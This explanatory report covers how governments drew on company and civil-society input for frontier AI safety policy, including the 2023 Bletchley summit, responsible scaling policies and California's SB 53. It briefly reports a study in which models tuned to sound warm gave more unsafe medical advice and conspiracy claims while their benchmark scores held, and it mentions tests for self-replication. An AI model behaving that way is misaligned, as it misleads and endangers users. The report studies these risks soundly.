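# How governments use industry and civil-society input in frontier AI safety policy

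## Why governments ask outsiders about frontier AI, and how

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of their time. A few companies build these models, and almost nobody else can afford to. Since 2023, governments have been trying to decide what rules the models need. Officials seldom have the models, the test results or enough specialists, so they ask outsiders, and most of those who answer have something at stake. Governments request companies' safety policies, invite guests to summits, publish drafts for comment, arrange to test models and listen to lobbyists.

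### The basic terms

The definition of frontier AI comes from the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the meeting that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park that November. The models it covers change as the technology advances. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, but the 2023 versions of all three are no longer at the frontier. Legislators need a more precise definition. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Some people dispute the word "frontier" itself because much of the summit's focus drew on a July 2023 paper by researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and several policy organisations, as the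 law firm Bristows noted in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI regulating potentially dangerous AI*.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the policy Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had in force in 2025, if a model could meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the company would tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compares twelve companies' frameworks. The report is the latest edition of a regular survey of the evidence on AI risks, commissioned by the governments at Bletchley, and drew on more than 100 experts. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement; Nvidia's adds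 persuasion and unlawful discrimination. Companies can rewrite their frameworks at any time. Anthropic (April 2026), on its page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, dates a comprehensive new version to 24 February 2026, weeks after the comparison appeared.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise, not enforced by law, that a company makes to a government. The best-known set is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen firms had signed when Computer Weekly reported on them in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A promise can later become a legal requirement. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

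Civil society means organisations that are neither government nor business, such as rights groups, trade unions, charities, think tanks and AI safety non-profits. Researchers who count participants define the category differently, so figures for "civil society" in two studies may cover different kinds of organisation. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) groups think tanks with universities and counts non-profits separately, while *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) treats universities as a separate category.

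### What officials cannot find out alone

Developers know what data they used, which safety problems arose in training and how a model performed in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as security and intellectual property, though secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed data. Outsiders can't simply repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would exceed $1 billion by 2027. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they have released. Officials therefore have few other people to ask about what next year's models will do. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, the UK government expected the few companies with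 the necessary resources to continue building leading models.

Developers do not know some of the answers either. They cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge in training, and nobody can yet offer a robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harm, so even an honest answer from a company may be wrong. Developers' incentives are also a problem. Victims and bystanders bear much of the loss when a system does harm, while a firm that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival. Aaronson and Moreno observe that officials rely on academics and executives who have developed or invested in AI, and who often have a direct interest in whether and how governments regulate it.

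People who use AI systems or are affected by them can know about harms that developers' tests miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. A laboratory that looked only at the benchmarks would have missed a problem that patients and ordinary users would have encountered. Similarly, victims of AI-generated intimate images made without their consent know that harm well, but most safety frameworks give it little emphasis. For such reasons, the report lists users and affected communities, alongside technical experts, as sources for identifying risks.

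*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of what AI researchers from many countries agree on, acknowledges that much of the world takes no part in discussions about AI, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI.

These problems are worse because the best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Officials may choose useless or harmful measures if they act early, but they may leave the public exposed if they wait for proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Outside input lets governments move sooner, but it means acting on claims they often cannot check.

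### Who takes part, and what they want

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, tend to favour rules close to what they already do. Anthropic's letter in support of SB 53 is an example. According to the analysis *SB 53* by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the company argued that the bill would formalise practices that it and several competitors already followed. It preferred disclosure duties to detailed technical mandates, and said that frontier safety would ideally be handled at the federal level. It also warned that, without a common duty, competition could tempt developers to cut back their own safety programmes.

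Smaller firms usually want thresholds that exempt them. Firms that publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run or modify a model, do not want publication banned. Trade associations represent many companies and tend to negotiate the text clause by clause. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless it was amended. They asked for stronger trade secret protection, lighter penalties and at least 60 days to fix violations. They also wanted the law to apply based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. That request conflicts with the interests of small firms that a revenue threshold would exempt.

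Academics commonly ask for access to models, data and the computing power that serious experiments need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* urges policymakers to set up transparency and reporting for frontier developers, partly because research depends on it. Academic advice is not always independent of industry. Tran and colleagues review earlier arguments that AI firms fund academic research and control much of the data and computing power it uses.

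Rights and labour groups mostly press governments about harms that people already suffer or can see coming at work, such as discrimination, surveillance and job losses. Non-profits concerned with catastrophic risk want tests for dangerous capabilities, reports of serious incidents and binding limits before a disaster happens. These two groups often disagree about priorities, because ministers' time and legislative space are scarce. At the Bletchley summit, for example, the UK government concentrated on misuse and on loss of control over advanced systems, and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international and domestic processes. Still, civil society, labour and AI safety groups all backed SB 53, perhaps because a duty to disclose helps both camps without requiring them to agree on which harm matters most.

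### Five levels of participation

How much say outsiders get varies widely. The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a body for people who run public engagement, describes a spectrum of five levels, each with an aim and a promise (IAP2, 2022).

| Level | Aim | Promise to the public | Frontier AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give balanced, objective information | Keep people informed | Livestream of speeches at Bletchley, 2023 |
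| Consult | Obtain feedback on analysis, alternatives or decisions | Listen, acknowledge concerns and explain what the input changed | US request for comment on open model weights, 2024 |
| Involve | Work directly with the public throughout | Reflect concerns in the options and explain what the input changed | California's expert report on frontier AI, 2025 (in part) |
| Collaborate | Work as partners on each part of the decision | Incorporate advice as far as possible | CalCompute consortium under SB 53 |
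| Empower | Leave the final decision to the public | Implement what the public decides | No clear example |

The American case shows how easily a consultation can fall short of the name. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, took comments from 20 February to 27 March 2024 and received 326. Its report that July mentioned the consultation, but Aaronson and Moreno found that it did not show how the comments had influenced it. They added two levels to IAP2's scale, "acknowledge" and "responsive", between "consult" and "involve", and placed AI consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia no higher than "acknowledge". That is arguably hard on Australia, whose government linked the submissions to a temporary expert group that it then set up. The rating for the United States could have been lower, because IAP2's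 promise for "consult" already includes explaining how public input influenced the decision.

California came closer to involvement. Governor Gavin Newsom asked three senior academic and policy figures for a report. Their team released a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited responses from several disciplines and sectors. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), has a chapter on the criticisms and the resulting changes. But the definition requires involvement "throughout", and most outsiders joined only after the draft was written.

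SB 53 goes further on one subject, public computing power. If the legislature supplies the money, a 14-member consortium will itself write the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. Universities and national laboratories get four seats, labour organisations three, public-interest groups three and technical experts four. The plan does not cover limits on dangerous models.

No comparable arrangement lets the public make a final decision. The closest one, SB 53, favours companies. Each large developer sets the risk thresholds in its own framework, and the law prescribes no particular standard for them.

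IAP2 considers different levels of the spectrum legitimate depending on goals, time, resources and public concern, so a higher level is not always better. A security matter, for example, may well justify a small meeting. In IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution*, practitioners asked for stronger promises and a less linear design. The spectrum is also hard to apply to frontier AI because it treats "the public" as a single party. At Bletchley, companies sat in the room while most citizens could watch speeches online, so the same event involved the two groups at different levels.

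### Access, evidence and influence

Three questions about any channel are easy to confuse but need separate answers: who gets access, whose evidence officials use, and whose preferences the final text reflects.

Access includes both who can take part and on what terms. Anyone could answer the NTIA's call, while the Bletchley summit had room for about 100 participants. Even when anyone can comment, some submissions are more useful to officials than others, partly because they differ in the evidence they supply. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 American government calls about AI, and sorted the senders into individuals, civil society, trade bodies, businesses, universities and government. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence, while civil society, universities and government bodies cited significantly more research and legal sources. The study measured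 what officials received, but not whether they relied on it.

Influence is the hardest of the three to establish, because an agency may cite a comment and change nothing. Tran and colleagues report an analysis by Love of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Outsiders can also have influence much earlier, through agenda-setting, by affecting which problems policymakers take up at all.

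SB 53 shows why the distinction matters. The bill was meant to implement the recommendations of Bommasani and colleagues, so expert evidence clearly influenced it. Yet legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, although it matched the experts' emphasis on outside evaluation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists that removal among changes made to address opponents' concerns. Trade associations quoted the same expert report to argue against the revenue threshold, which stayed in the bill. Both sides had access and could cite the same evidence, but neither got everything it asked for.

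If a rule matches what one group wanted, that is weak evidence that the group influenced it, because officials may have held the same view from the start. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for this warning about regulatory capture, where policy consistently serves the regulated industry because of that industry's own efforts. Earlier drafts, dated submissions and officials' stated reasons are better evidence of influence.

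### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

The dates below mark the main opportunities for outside input and the texts that followed. The date of California's law comes from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The dates for New York's RAISE Act, a similar measure, come from *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, October 2026) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

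| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The UK government publishes a white paper on AI regulation | The white paper |
| July 2023 | Researchers from developers and policy organisations publish *Frontier AI Regulation* | Bristows |
| September 2023 | UK ministers and envoys begin formal talks with countries, companies and civil society before the summit | UK government |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden issues an executive order on AI, since rescinded, that requires the NTIA to gather public comments | Aaronson and Moreno |
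| 1–2 November 2023 | The AI Safety Summit meets at Bletchley Park | UK government |
| February–March 2024 | The NTIA takes comments on open model weights | Aaronson and Moreno |
| 21 May 2024 | Companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit | UK government |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, and requests an expert report | Bommasani and colleagues |
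| 17 June 2025 | The California experts publish their final report | Bommasani and colleagues |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose models can show that they meet their legal duties | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | AGORA |
| February 2026 | The second *International AI Safety Report* appears | Bengio and colleagues |
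| August 2026 | Researchers publish the second Singapore Consensus | *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* |
| November 2026 | Developers must begin to register under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 | WXXI News; Mondaq |

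## How company safety policies became UK guidance in October 2023

In the weeks before the Bletchley summit, the UK government asked leading AI developers to explain how they managed the risks of their models. On 27 October 2023, about six weeks after its first public request, it published their answers along with its own paper describing 42 practices that developers might adopt. Officials called the paper the world's first overview of emerging safety processes for frontier AI.

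### The request and the replies

Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, told MPs in a written statement that one of the government's five objectives for the summit was to identify what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer (*UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, UK Parliament, 2023). In a mid-September speech at CogX, a London technology festival, she invited developers to put forward plans for "responsible capability scaling". TechInformed reported that under such a plan, a company would state which risks it would monitor and what it would do if it found them, up to slowing or pausing its work until it had better safeguards. She said such plans should become as common as smoke alarms in kitchens. By 25 September she was predicting "some agreement with companies" on the idea at the summit, according to LBC's *Tech Secretary hoping for agreement over AI safety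 'smoke alarm' at summit* (2023).

The government's request covered nine areas, including scaling, testing, cyber security and the data that companies use in training. Officials later described the recipients only as "several leading AI companies", and sources differ on how many there were. The UK government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, named six that were publishing: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's index of the replies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (UK government, 2023), which has the same main title as its guidance, adds a seventh, Inflection. The UK government's *Policy Updates*, on the summit website, also linked to replies from seven companies, each covering all nine areas.

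Both counts are probably right for different days, with six companies answering by 27 October and Inflection following within days. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit concerned with human extinction from AI, reviewed the replies just before the summit and left out Inflection's, calling it a late addition. The index is dated 27 October, but officials can add to a web page after they first publish it. It is unclear whether Donelan asked Inflection in September and it answered late, or asked it later than the others.

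### Nine areas, 42 practices

The UK government's guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), uses the same nine headings as the request and lists three to eight practices under each.

| Area | Practices | One example | Origin of the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | Decide in advance what level of risk would trigger extra safeguards | Scaling policies from an evaluator and a developer |
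| Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | Let independent evaluators test a model before release | Company commitments, July 2023 |
| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | Report safety incidents and near misses to government | Company commitments, July 2023 |
| Security controls, including securing model weights | 8 | Screen staff according to what they can reach | Company commitments, July 2023 |
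| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | Give outsiders a clear way to report flaws | Company commitments, July 2023 |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Explore watermarks that survive attempts to remove them | Company commitments, July 2023 |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | 4 | Study effects on jobs and misinformation with outside researchers | Company commitments, July 2023 |
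| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | 6 | Prepare to withdraw a model quickly | Added in the UK paper |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | Search training data for material that could create dangerous capabilities | Added in the UK paper |

Six of the nine headings came from promises that many of the same companies had made to the White House that July. Officials thought managing the risks would probably take more than those promises, and suggested adding the last two areas.

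Some of the suggested practices were demanding, and no British law required them in 2023. For red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, the government suggested giving outside evaluators versions of a model without its safety measures, so that they could see what a user might get by bypassing them. It also suggested letting evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further), because anyone who obtained the weights could do the same. Before a large training run, a developer could tell the authorities how much computing power it planned to use, what dangerous capabilities it expected, and why the run did not pose an unacceptable risk.

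### What status the paper had

The UK government described its paper as a snapshot of promising ideas and a "potential menu" of policies for a very small number of companies. The paper consolidated thinking from research institutes, academia, companies and civil society. Some companies already used some of the practices, while academics and non-profits were still discussing others. The government said the paper "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted" and that it was neither suggesting nor mandating any particular combination of policies. It also said that some of the ideas might prove unworkable or undesirable, and that companies were best placed to judge which ones applied.

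Officials also wanted the paper to help readers of the company policies understand "what good policy might look like", which gave it some force as a standard despite the disclaimers. Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the British professional body for computing, said in the government's press release that the practices set a new bar for research and development. Donelan was also less guarded after the summit. On 9 November she told the House of Commons that the government had secured the main companies' policies and a catalogue of possible ones, "ensuring transparency and a race to the top", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Publication had made the companies easier to compare, but her claim that they would compete to be safer was a prediction, made less than two weeks after the replies came out.

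Nine organisations and four Oxford academics commented on drafts, discussed research questions or suggested practices. The organisations included the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Future of Life Institute, RAND and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. The list includes no trade union, consumer group or body representing people harmed by AI systems. Officials also showed the document to the companies before publication. They did not record who suggested what, or what they changed after the companies read it. The acknowledgements therefore show who had access, but readers can judge influence only by comparing the guidance with earlier texts, and responsible capability scaling is the area where such texts exist.

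### Where responsible capability scaling came from

The idea took shape at ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a US non-profit. ARC Evals tested whether AI models could do dangerous things such as copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. METR has been its name since December 2023, when it became a separate organisation. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), dated 26 September, the team described a policy in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. A good policy would have five parts:

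- limits, meaning the observations that would show a model to be too dangerous to scale further;
- protections, meaning the safeguards that the developer needs to contain the risk;
- evaluation, meaning tests that catch warning signs early;
- response, including readiness to pause;
- accountability, including ways for outsiders to check and criticise.

One of the team's examples was a model able to guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to make sure that no user could get such help and that nobody could steal the model's weights. If it could not keep users from getting such help, it should not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it could not prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as possible and stop developing further models with such capabilities until its security improved.

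Anthropic (2023) had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy a week earlier, on 19 September, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its current model, at level 2, for systems with early signs of dangerous capabilities that do not yet add significant risk. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and replicating on its own. Higher levels required stronger security and stricter conditions for release. Anthropic would pause scaling or delay deployment if it became able to build models before it could meet the requirements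 for them.

The publication dates don't reliably show who influenced whom, because Donelan's CogX speech came before both documents. ARC Evals cited that speech in a footnote, and Anthropic credited emerging government proposals in the UK, EU and US alongside ARC's work. Officials had probably met the idea in conversation or in drafts. They could have heard it directly from Paul Christiano of ARC, whom ARC Evals credited with much of the concept's intellectual content. He sat on the external advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government unit then recruiting researchers to evaluate frontier models. ARC was also one of the nine organisations that contributed to the paper, though these links don't show who persuaded whom.

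### What officials kept, added and softened

The government's seven practices on scaling include all five of ARC Evals' parts. Companies should assess risks before developing and deploying a model, set thresholds in advance, tie safeguards to each threshold, prepare to pause, and make named people accountable. Officials also kept the emphasis on observable triggers, saying that thresholds should be specific enough for observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had reached one. The paper conceded that tests alone could not yet show this reliably for every risk, so it also let companies use expert forecasts and unexpected findings.

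Anthropic's policy dealt with catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the UK government wanted assessments to cover all plausible and consequential risks. Its examples of unacceptable outcomes included a significant increase in fraud. Under its guidance, companies would also consult the government and other outsiders on where to set thresholds. They would tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold and which safeguards they proposed, then report again before deployment.

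Two other additions resemble ordinary safety regulation. After applying its safeguards, a company would assess the remaining risk and could accept it only if it was "as low as reasonably practicable", a test used in other industries. It would also release models in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones. This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights openly, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

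The government softened company policy most clearly on pausing. Anthropic had committed to pausing, while the government asked developers to "make preparations to pause", for instance by warning customers that they might lose access. But under another of the government's practices, developers would commit in advance to taking certain steps only if specific safeguards were in place, and a company that followed it would have to stop in much the same circumstances. The government's wording was closer to that of the evaluator ARC Evals, which had asked whether a developer was "prepared to pause", than to Anthropic's. Officials also asked developers to consider a model's potential benefits when assessing its risks, which leaves more room for a decision to go ahead.

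Officials left out Anthropic's safety levels and its numerical test for autonomy. They also left out ARC Evals' suggestion that a policy might commit to an indefinite pause if AI could bring about human extinction, and its proposed exception for competition. The exception would in some circumstances have let a developer keep scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other remedy, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have had to admit to its staff, its board and the state that its own scaling was no longer safe. Omitting the exception closed a loophole, but it also left the guidance without advice for a cautious company whose competitors ignore it.

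OpenAI may have slightly influenced the UK government's wording, though the similarity could be a coincidence. OpenAI called its unfinished plan a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", avoiding the word "scaling" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without much more scale. When Donelan opened the summit, she invited developers to discuss "responsible, risk-informed capability scaling", according to *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, from the UK government.

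Anthropic welcomed the government's position. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the request, Anthropic said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies and hoped they would then compete to solve safety problems. As with its later support for SB 53, the company was recommending what it already did, so officials had reason to check its advice against the views of people who had nothing to gain from it.

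### The Leverhulme Centre's scores

Before the summit opened, a group of researchers had turned the government's list of 42 practices into a scoring system. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre based at Cambridge, published the results by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Fifteen assessors, including academics, specialists in AI regulation and technical researchers, compared the six replies of 27 October with the list. A company got two points for each practice its policy met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score.

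| Company | Score | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Data controls and audits |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Had not yet published a scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Had not yet published its scaling policy |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights; monitoring of misuse |

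These figures are less precise than they look. Each of the 42 practices is scored out of two points, so one point equals 1.2 percentage points, and that is all that separates OpenAI from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that no company met more than 82% of the practices, but the score includes half marks. Anthropic's 82% is about 69 points, which a company could reach while clearly meeting only 27 practices, or 64%. Every practice also counts equally, so preparing to pause a dangerous training run earns the same two points as exploring a database of AI-generated content.

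The bigger limitation is that the assessors graded documents. Anthropic seems to have taken the questions about data to mean its users' data rather than its training data, and it lost marks for what it left out, so its score doesn't show how well it handled training data. Amazon lost marks because its reply was short, whatever its engineers were doing. A careless company could therefore outscore a careful one by writing a better reply. It is also unclear how long before publication the companies saw the full list of practices. They knew the nine headings, but some may have written their replies without knowing the criteria the assessors would use. The government had not claimed that the list was best practice, and said in its press release that nobody had yet established best practices for frontier AI development.

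Still, outsiders can hold a company to a published policy, and the lack of one is informative. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy, although Donelan had been promoting the idea for six weeks. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data, or of being ready to withdraw a model rapidly in case of worst-case misuse. None did particularly well on sharing information with governments. The paper included practices that none of the six companies could claim, so officials had not simply copied what the companies told them. All six met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", but Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suggested that the wording was too vague to distinguish between them.

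Other readers ranked the companies similarly. Soares put Anthropic first, Amazon second to last and Meta last. Matthew Gray, who had read the replies more closely and whose views Soares reported, rated OpenAI about equal to Anthropic and agreed about the bottom two. Both judged the quality of the policies, which the Leverhulme group had not tried to do, so the agreement suggests that the gap between top and bottom was not just a product of the scoring method. But everyone had read the same documents, and Gray doubted how much anyone could learn from them. For example, one company offered up to $15,000 for reports of flaws and another up to $20,000, and he saw no obvious way to tell whether the difference mattered. He thought a meaningful evaluation would have to look at the companies' track records and other statements.

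### Whether existing practice was the right place to start

Soares considered the government's request a useful step and most of its nine areas reasonable, but he objected that nothing a company could write under those headings would address the main danger. He believed that any technical work towards AI smarter than humans carried an unacceptable risk, so no developer could scale frontier systems responsibly. He also thought scaling policies put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because they let a developer continue by default until it met some vaguely defined warning sign. He wanted developers to hold back by default and scale only when they could show a pressing need.

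Soares then asked what would happen if the tests worked, and leading companies found dangerous capabilities and announced that they could not safely continue. With smaller groups not far behind, he argued, a pause by the leaders would gain little time, and only governments could stop the rest. He wanted governments to plan for that situation, cap the computing power available to developers, monitor advanced chips and halt the development of better ones. He also wanted independent actuaries to estimate the risk that each company posed, because every company would otherwise describe itself as careful enough.

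His call to stop depends on his view that current methods cannot produce safe superhuman AI, which many researchers dispute. His points about independent assessment and about what follows a failed test don't depend on that view. Somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand would still want an outsider to check the estimate, and to know who acts when one company stops and its rivals don't. The government's paper partly addresses the first point by recommending external evaluation and independent audits, but it left the companies to decide whether to accept them. It contains almost nothing on the second point because it addresses companies one at a time.

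Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, argued in *Figuring on Biggering* that policymakers cannot simply adopt the way companies frame the risks of scale. Developers think of scale mainly as larger models with new abilities, but many of a technology's risks come from how many people use it and how society changes around it. He contrasted Facebook in a Harvard dormitory with Facebook at billions of users. The UK paper did recommend small releases before large ones, and research that drew on the experience of affected communities, but it left companies to organise that research and decide what followed from it.

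ARC Evals (now METR) made the best case for starting with existing practice. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend scaling policies to replace regulation. It reworded that passage on 26 October, the day before the UK paper came out, because readers worried that it would seem to be offering a substitute. It argued that a company can adopt a policy in months, find out which tests give false alarms and revise its rules, while outsiders compare the results. Regulators can then start from methods that someone has tried and hire people who have used them, and they will probably demand more than the companies demanded of themselves. The approach also appeals to people who disagree about the danger, because if the tests are good, development stops only where dangerous capabilities appear. METR acknowledged that the tests might not be good enough, because the science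 behind them was very new.

In October 2023, only one of the six companies had published a scaling policy. Many more developers have since published safety frameworks, in line with the Seoul commitments, and laws such as SB 53 now require them. The UK paper was one of several influences on this growth, and nobody has isolated its contribution. The number of frameworks also doesn't show whether companies follow them, which was Soares's complaint about the first six replies.

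## Who was invited to the 2023 AI Safety Summit and who set its scope

While collecting the companies' safety policies, the UK government was also deciding which risks the Bletchley summit would cover and who would attend. It settled the risks first, publishing the summit's objectives and the two risks it planned to focus on before its official workshops with outside groups began in October 2023.

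### How the government set the scope

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023. The Council on Foreign Relations' *UK AI Summit* noted early criticism that the only outside voices in the announcement were technology chief executives. A member of the House of Lords then asked how the government would include civil society, academics and people harmed by algorithms. Viscount Camrose, a junior technology minister, replied that officials were still "exploring how best to ensure representation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), although he could already say that the summit was meant to agree how to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from the newest AI.

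In early September, the UK government published five objectives for the summit. The same week, Sunak's two representatives, the technology investor Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, began formal talks with other countries and frontier AI organisations, and Donelan held a roundtable with civil society groups. The introduction paper came out on 25 September. The first of the four official workshops took place on 11 October and the last on 25 October, a week before the summit.

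In the paper, the UK government gave biological and cyber attacks as examples of misuse, and described loss of control as a risk from advanced systems that people would want to keep aligned with their values and intentions. Its definition of AI safety was much wider and included psychological and economic harm to individuals as well as nations, so a discriminatory hiring system would count as a safety problem. The government left such harms to existing work at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process, and to domestic work under its own March white paper.

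Clifford also gave MPs urgency as a reason. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected models with 10 to 100 times that investment in 2024. Neither governments nor developers could predict what those models would be able to do.

Developers therefore had early access to the people planning the summit, but that doesn't prove they chose its subject. Several safety non-profits also wanted governments to focus on catastrophic risks, and ministers may have held that view already.

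### The dispute over "frontier AI"

The argument about scope was partly about the term "frontier model". In July 2023, the month *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared, four AI companies launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, the Forum defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Critics said this definition would let companies delay regulation and exempt their current products from it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute called "frontier model" an undefinable moving target that excluded existing models from governance. In September the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

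Strait's objection fits the Forum's definition better than the government's. Read literally, the Forum's wording covers only models more capable than any existing model. The UK definition also included models that matched the most capable ones of the day, so existing models counted. But a model could drop out of the UK definition when a competitor overtook it, even if it was doing as much harm as before.

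The government said it had built on definitions of frontier AI from both companies and civil society. Clifford later told MPs that the term's meaning had been contentious before the summit, and counted a shared statement of it among the summit's achievements. The term also has defenders outside industry. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns against limiting AI governance to them. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* argues that definitions can influence policy agendas and how well laws work.

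### Who was on the list

Two weeks before the summit, the UK's technology department refused to name the guests. It told campaigners that this was normal for such events, according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* (2023). By 31 October, the day before the summit opened, the government had published a guest list of 120 governments and organisations, not counting the UK.

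The government put 46 of them under "academia and civil society". That heading covers very different kinds of organisation, including the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state research funder that Clifford chaired. The table divides the 46 into smaller groups, though other people might divide them a little differently.

| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governments other than the UK | 27 | United States, China, India, Kenya |
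| Industry and related organisations | 40 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tencent, techUK |
| Universities and academic institutes | 19 | Stanford, Oxford, Mila |
| Academies and public research bodies | 7 | Royal Society, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Civil society | 18 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Future of Life Institute |
| Others under the same heading | 2 | African Commission on Human and People's Rights, Cohere for AI |
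| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, OECD, European Commission |

About seven of the 18 civil society bodies work largely on the dangers of advanced AI: the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center, Concordia AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the funder Open Philanthropy. Another five or so are better known for work on systems already in use: the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and the Centre for Democracy and Technology. The rest are three large think tanks (RAND, Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment), the Partnership on AI, the Collective Intelligence Project and Real ML. Almost all 18 are British or American, and the list includes no trade union, consumer group or general human rights charity.

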